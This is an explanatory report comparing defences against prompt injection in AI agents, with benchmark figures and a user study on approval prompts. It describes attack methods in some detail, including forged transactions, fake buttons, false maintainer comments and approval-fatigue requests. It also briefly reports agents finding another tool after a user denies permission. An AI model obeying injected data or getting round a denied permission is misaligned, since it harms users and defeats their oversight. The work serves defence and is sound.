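Random field names fail when the agent processes a whole list. Suppose Dana asks for the total of this month's payments, and an outsider has sent a payment whose description imitates a second transaction. The assistant does not need to look up a particular field, so it adds up everything that looks like a transaction, including the false one with no suffix. The method also requires data with named fields or identifiers, but many agents also read plain text or Markdown.

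A program can also strip quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from outside text before the model reads it. On the same test, this reduced attack success to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web page data, but it damaged legitimate web addresses and file paths. The models' accuracy on ordinary JSON questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, and on web pages from 97.8–100% to 67.2–80.6%. If the conference organiser sent Dana a link to the registration form, her assistant might be unable to open it. Choi and colleagues consider stripping impractical and left it out of their test of complete agents.

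### The defences compared

That test used GPT-5.2, 96 ordinary *AgentDojo* tasks, 108 data injections and 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction injections. With no added defence, 0.2% of the instruction injections succeeded, and the rate never rose above 0.7% with any defence. The results for data injections were very different:

| Defence | Method | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
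| None added | The model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Input filter | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Output checker | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Fixed plan | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Unpredictable suffixes | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Quarantined model only | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Quarantined model and labels | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules for actions | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Labels that also cover implicit flows | 0% |

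The input filter flagged 326 of the instruction injections but none of the data injections. The output checker allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14 and gave unrelated reasons for the rest, which could have misled the reviewer.

The fixed plan helped slightly, although the attacks did not change it. Choi and colleagues suspect that the executor attended more closely to the structure of the data because it only had to run the planned calls and return their results.

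The next four defences are too close to rank. Progent let through 24 attacks, normal CaMeL 25, the quarantined model alone 27 and random field names 31. In normal CaMeL, a value lost its label when the quarantined model extracted it from a tool result, so untrusted data could pass the policy check. Choi and colleagues reported this fault to CaMeL's developers, and a repaired version might stop more attacks.

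Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% (83 tasks) to 36.5% (35 tasks). The agent completed 83.3% with random field names and 81.4% with Progent. Either of these seems a better choice than strict CaMeL for a mail assistant, though an attack that succeeds more than a fifth of the time is still a serious risk if the agent can also make payments.

These figures come from one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and from running the same set of attacks against every defence. An attacker who knew Progent's rules could look for a harmful action that they permit, so the 22.2% for Progent may be too low. Strict CaMeL is less vulnerable to new wording, because its labels do not depend on how convincing the text is.

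*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also compared several defences, using new test cases built from a classification of prompt injections. Without a defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, only 2.5% did, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks. With the filter PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These percentages fit a set of 40 cases, in which PromptArmor would have let through only two more attacks than CaMeL. PromptArmor may be less effective against a persistent attacker, because it did much worse against the revised attacks in Wang and colleagues' AppWorld test.

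### Lowering the cost of tracking

Strict tracking blocks so much because labels spread. If the assistant reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards may count as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Several groups tried to reduce this overblocking in 2026.

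Agents that use labels usually don't know the security policy, so they accidentally attempt actions it restricts. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built PRUDENTIA, an agent that can see the labels and rules when it plans. It must justify any decision to read untrusted text directly, and it can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email contains ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately.

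On *AgentDojo* with OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, an earlier agent with labels. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent without labels. OpenAI released both models in 2025 and has since replaced them, but the gains come mainly from the design around the model.

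No attack succeeded in this test, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject any action that came from an injection. A person needs to be just as careful when endorsing data. If Dana endorsed the newsletter because it looked harmless, the forged note inside it would become trusted data too.

In a second test, on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, PRUDENTIA hid the text of users' posts in variables and left the sites' own buttons visible. None of the attacks succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. Hiding the text would also keep a fake "read more" button out of the main model's list of real buttons. However, the tasks only involved commenting or voting on a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on what a post said. The method also requires the page-reading tool to identify which parts of a page strangers wrote.

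*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing unnecessary source labels. If Dana's assistant reads ten emails and only one affects its answer, a cautious system still labels the answer with all ten sources. Sightline runs the recorded text through the model again and examines its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one token to another, to measure how much the output drew on each part of the input. It then uses a trained classifier to decide which parts mattered.

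When Xu and colleagues set Sightline to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Each check took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. The forged note would normally keep its label, because it did affect the answer. But the 1% limit is an average that holds only if new inputs resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker could write inputs that don't.

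Programming languages offer another way to enforce provenance. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), an agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, whose type system can restrict what a program may do. The paper's example is an agent that compiles a bibliography. Only the function that fetches records from a chosen database can create an entry of the type "trusted", and the function that writes the file accepts only that type. If the agent invents an entry, the type checker rejects the program before it runs. In separate tests on *AgentDojo*, agents built with this approach completed more tasks than CaMeL.

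A simpler measure is to give sensitive tools to separate agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that this can reduce how much ordinary work the labels block. Dana could have one agent read newsletters and another, which never sees them, send her receipts.

### Permissions and separate checks

The simplest protection against a fabricated procedure is to withhold the tool it needs. An assistant that can only read Dana's mailbox cannot save a menu to the archive, however convincing the records procedure is. Security engineers call this least privilege: a program gets only the permissions its task requires. In the Cline incident, an agent whose job was to sort issues could also run commands, which the false setup step required.

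Government agencies give similar advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the guidance, ASD's ACSC (the Australian agency) and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They warn against giving an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and against checking permissions only when the system starts.

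The guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The guidance also recommends checking tool responses for malicious instructions. That might catch the records procedure but not the note from Tomas.

Permissions alone cannot handle the conference case, because registering Dana really does require sending her receipt to an outside address. The assistant has to find out whether the requirement is genuine. It could check the organiser's official site, using an address that Dana supplied or that it already had, not a link in the email. For the records procedure, it could consult the company's policy collection. Approvals should likewise come from the system that records them.

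Confirmation has to come through a channel that the attacker cannot use. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes two failures from an earlier study, *Agents of Chaos*. In one, two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email, but then tried to verify their owner's identity by asking a chat account that might also have been compromised. In the other, an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the person who had requested it, who was not the owner.

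The surrounding program can more safely run a check itself and block the action if the check fails, because an outsider may be able to fake a result that appears as text in the context. For coding agents, the program could compare a comment's supposed author with GitHub's record before it runs a command attributed to a maintainer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or code changes from an authenticated maintainer, could justify looser restrictions. A signature shows who approved the text, but a careless maintainer could still sign bad advice.

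For error messages, Patel and Pai recommend separating technical error codes from help text. A tool could report an expired login with a code from a fixed list, and the agent program could then decide which recovery steps to allow. The program would still treat any advice in the message as outside data. A hostile tool could still report a false code, but it could not add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger. Patel and Pai also recommend confirming that an error came from the system and asking the user before following any instruction in it. They did not test these measures separately, although the production agents that resisted their false errors already required approval for some commands.

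### Why confirmation prompts failed

A person who approves each important action could, in principle, catch whatever the other defences miss. The products that Choi and colleagues attacked did ask for confirmation, but the prompts left out the information the user needed:

| Attack | What the prompt showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| False button on a shopping site | That Claude wanted to click on the site | Which button, and that it would make a purchase |
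| False comment from a maintainer | The command, described as the maintainer's suggestion | Who really wrote the comment |
| False record of a code review | The command to merge the change | That the agent had never fetched the real code |

The second prompt was misleading because the agent had mistaken the comment for a maintainer's, and its explanation repeated that mistake to the user as a reason to approve. In the third attack, the agent's visible reasoning described the harmless change that the attacker had invented. Choi and colleagues judged that users would probably approve these requests, but did not measure how many would.

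A prompt that describes the real action would fix the first problem. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of a web page with a button labelled "Save draft" that actually transfers money. A prompt that copies the label looks harmless, but one that takes its details from the underlying form shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount, and that all three came from the page. European payment rules are similar. Kodathala and colleagues explain that a payer's authentication code must be tied to a specific amount and payee, both visible to the payer, and that changing either makes the code invalid.

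They built a system that does this for agents. A program outside the agent's control writes the approval card from the exact tool call, then runs only that call. In one example, the agent tries to send a report to the user's boss and secretly copy it to an outsider. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, as they do in some real products. All 15 approved the request when the agent described it but refused it when the card listed both recipients.

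Across all tests with these models, the share of attacks caught rose from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. In a separate test with a simulated approver that compared the card with the task, attacks that relied on a false description succeeded 3% of the time instead of 54%. None of these approvers was a person, so the results do not show how often users would notice the same details.

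The prompt already showed the user the real command, which was not enough to stop the false maintainer. The user also needed to know where the recommendation came from. A useful prompt would have used GitHub's records to identify the comment's author and show that this person was not a maintainer. For the code review, it would have listed the steps the agent had actually taken, which did not include fetching the code. Kolluri and colleagues similarly suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, since an attacker cannot alter the labels.

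### What people approve

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts of this kind on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look correct, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

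Each volunteer saw one of four prompts and judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
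| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last prompt quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action and recipient, described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed action in one statement, and linked that statement to the recorded events behind it. For the invoices, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The prompt did not state whether this broke the rule, so the volunteers still had to decide.

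Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. The last prompt's advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

Even with the best prompt, they approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half the requests they judged were harmful. Real attacks are much rarer, so an ordinary user has less reason to be suspicious and might approve a larger share of them.

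The prompt also depends on the software that reconstructs the history. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it missed one, the user would see nothing unusual. When the monitor blocked actions instead of only describing them, one agent carried out a harmful action in 5.0% of runs, down from 43.3%.

Asking users for approval too often makes them less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent was running with automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action's effect. A compromised agent can exploit this fatigue by sending one request after another. This tactic succeeded against a simulated human approver 45% to 60% of the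 time, even with the approval system that Kodathala and colleagues built.

It therefore makes sense to save confirmation for actions that could do real damage. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend it for actions such as deleting critical records, and advise that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. An agent that has misread its data may not ask for it. Dana's assistant would not have asked for approval under either rule, because answering a question about lunch is not dangerous. But its answer could have included the real sender's address from the mail service, giving her a chance to notice that Tomas had not written the note.

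*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action. It also points out that agents look for another route when a user denies permission, so refusing one tool call may not stop the agent from reaching the same result with a different tool.
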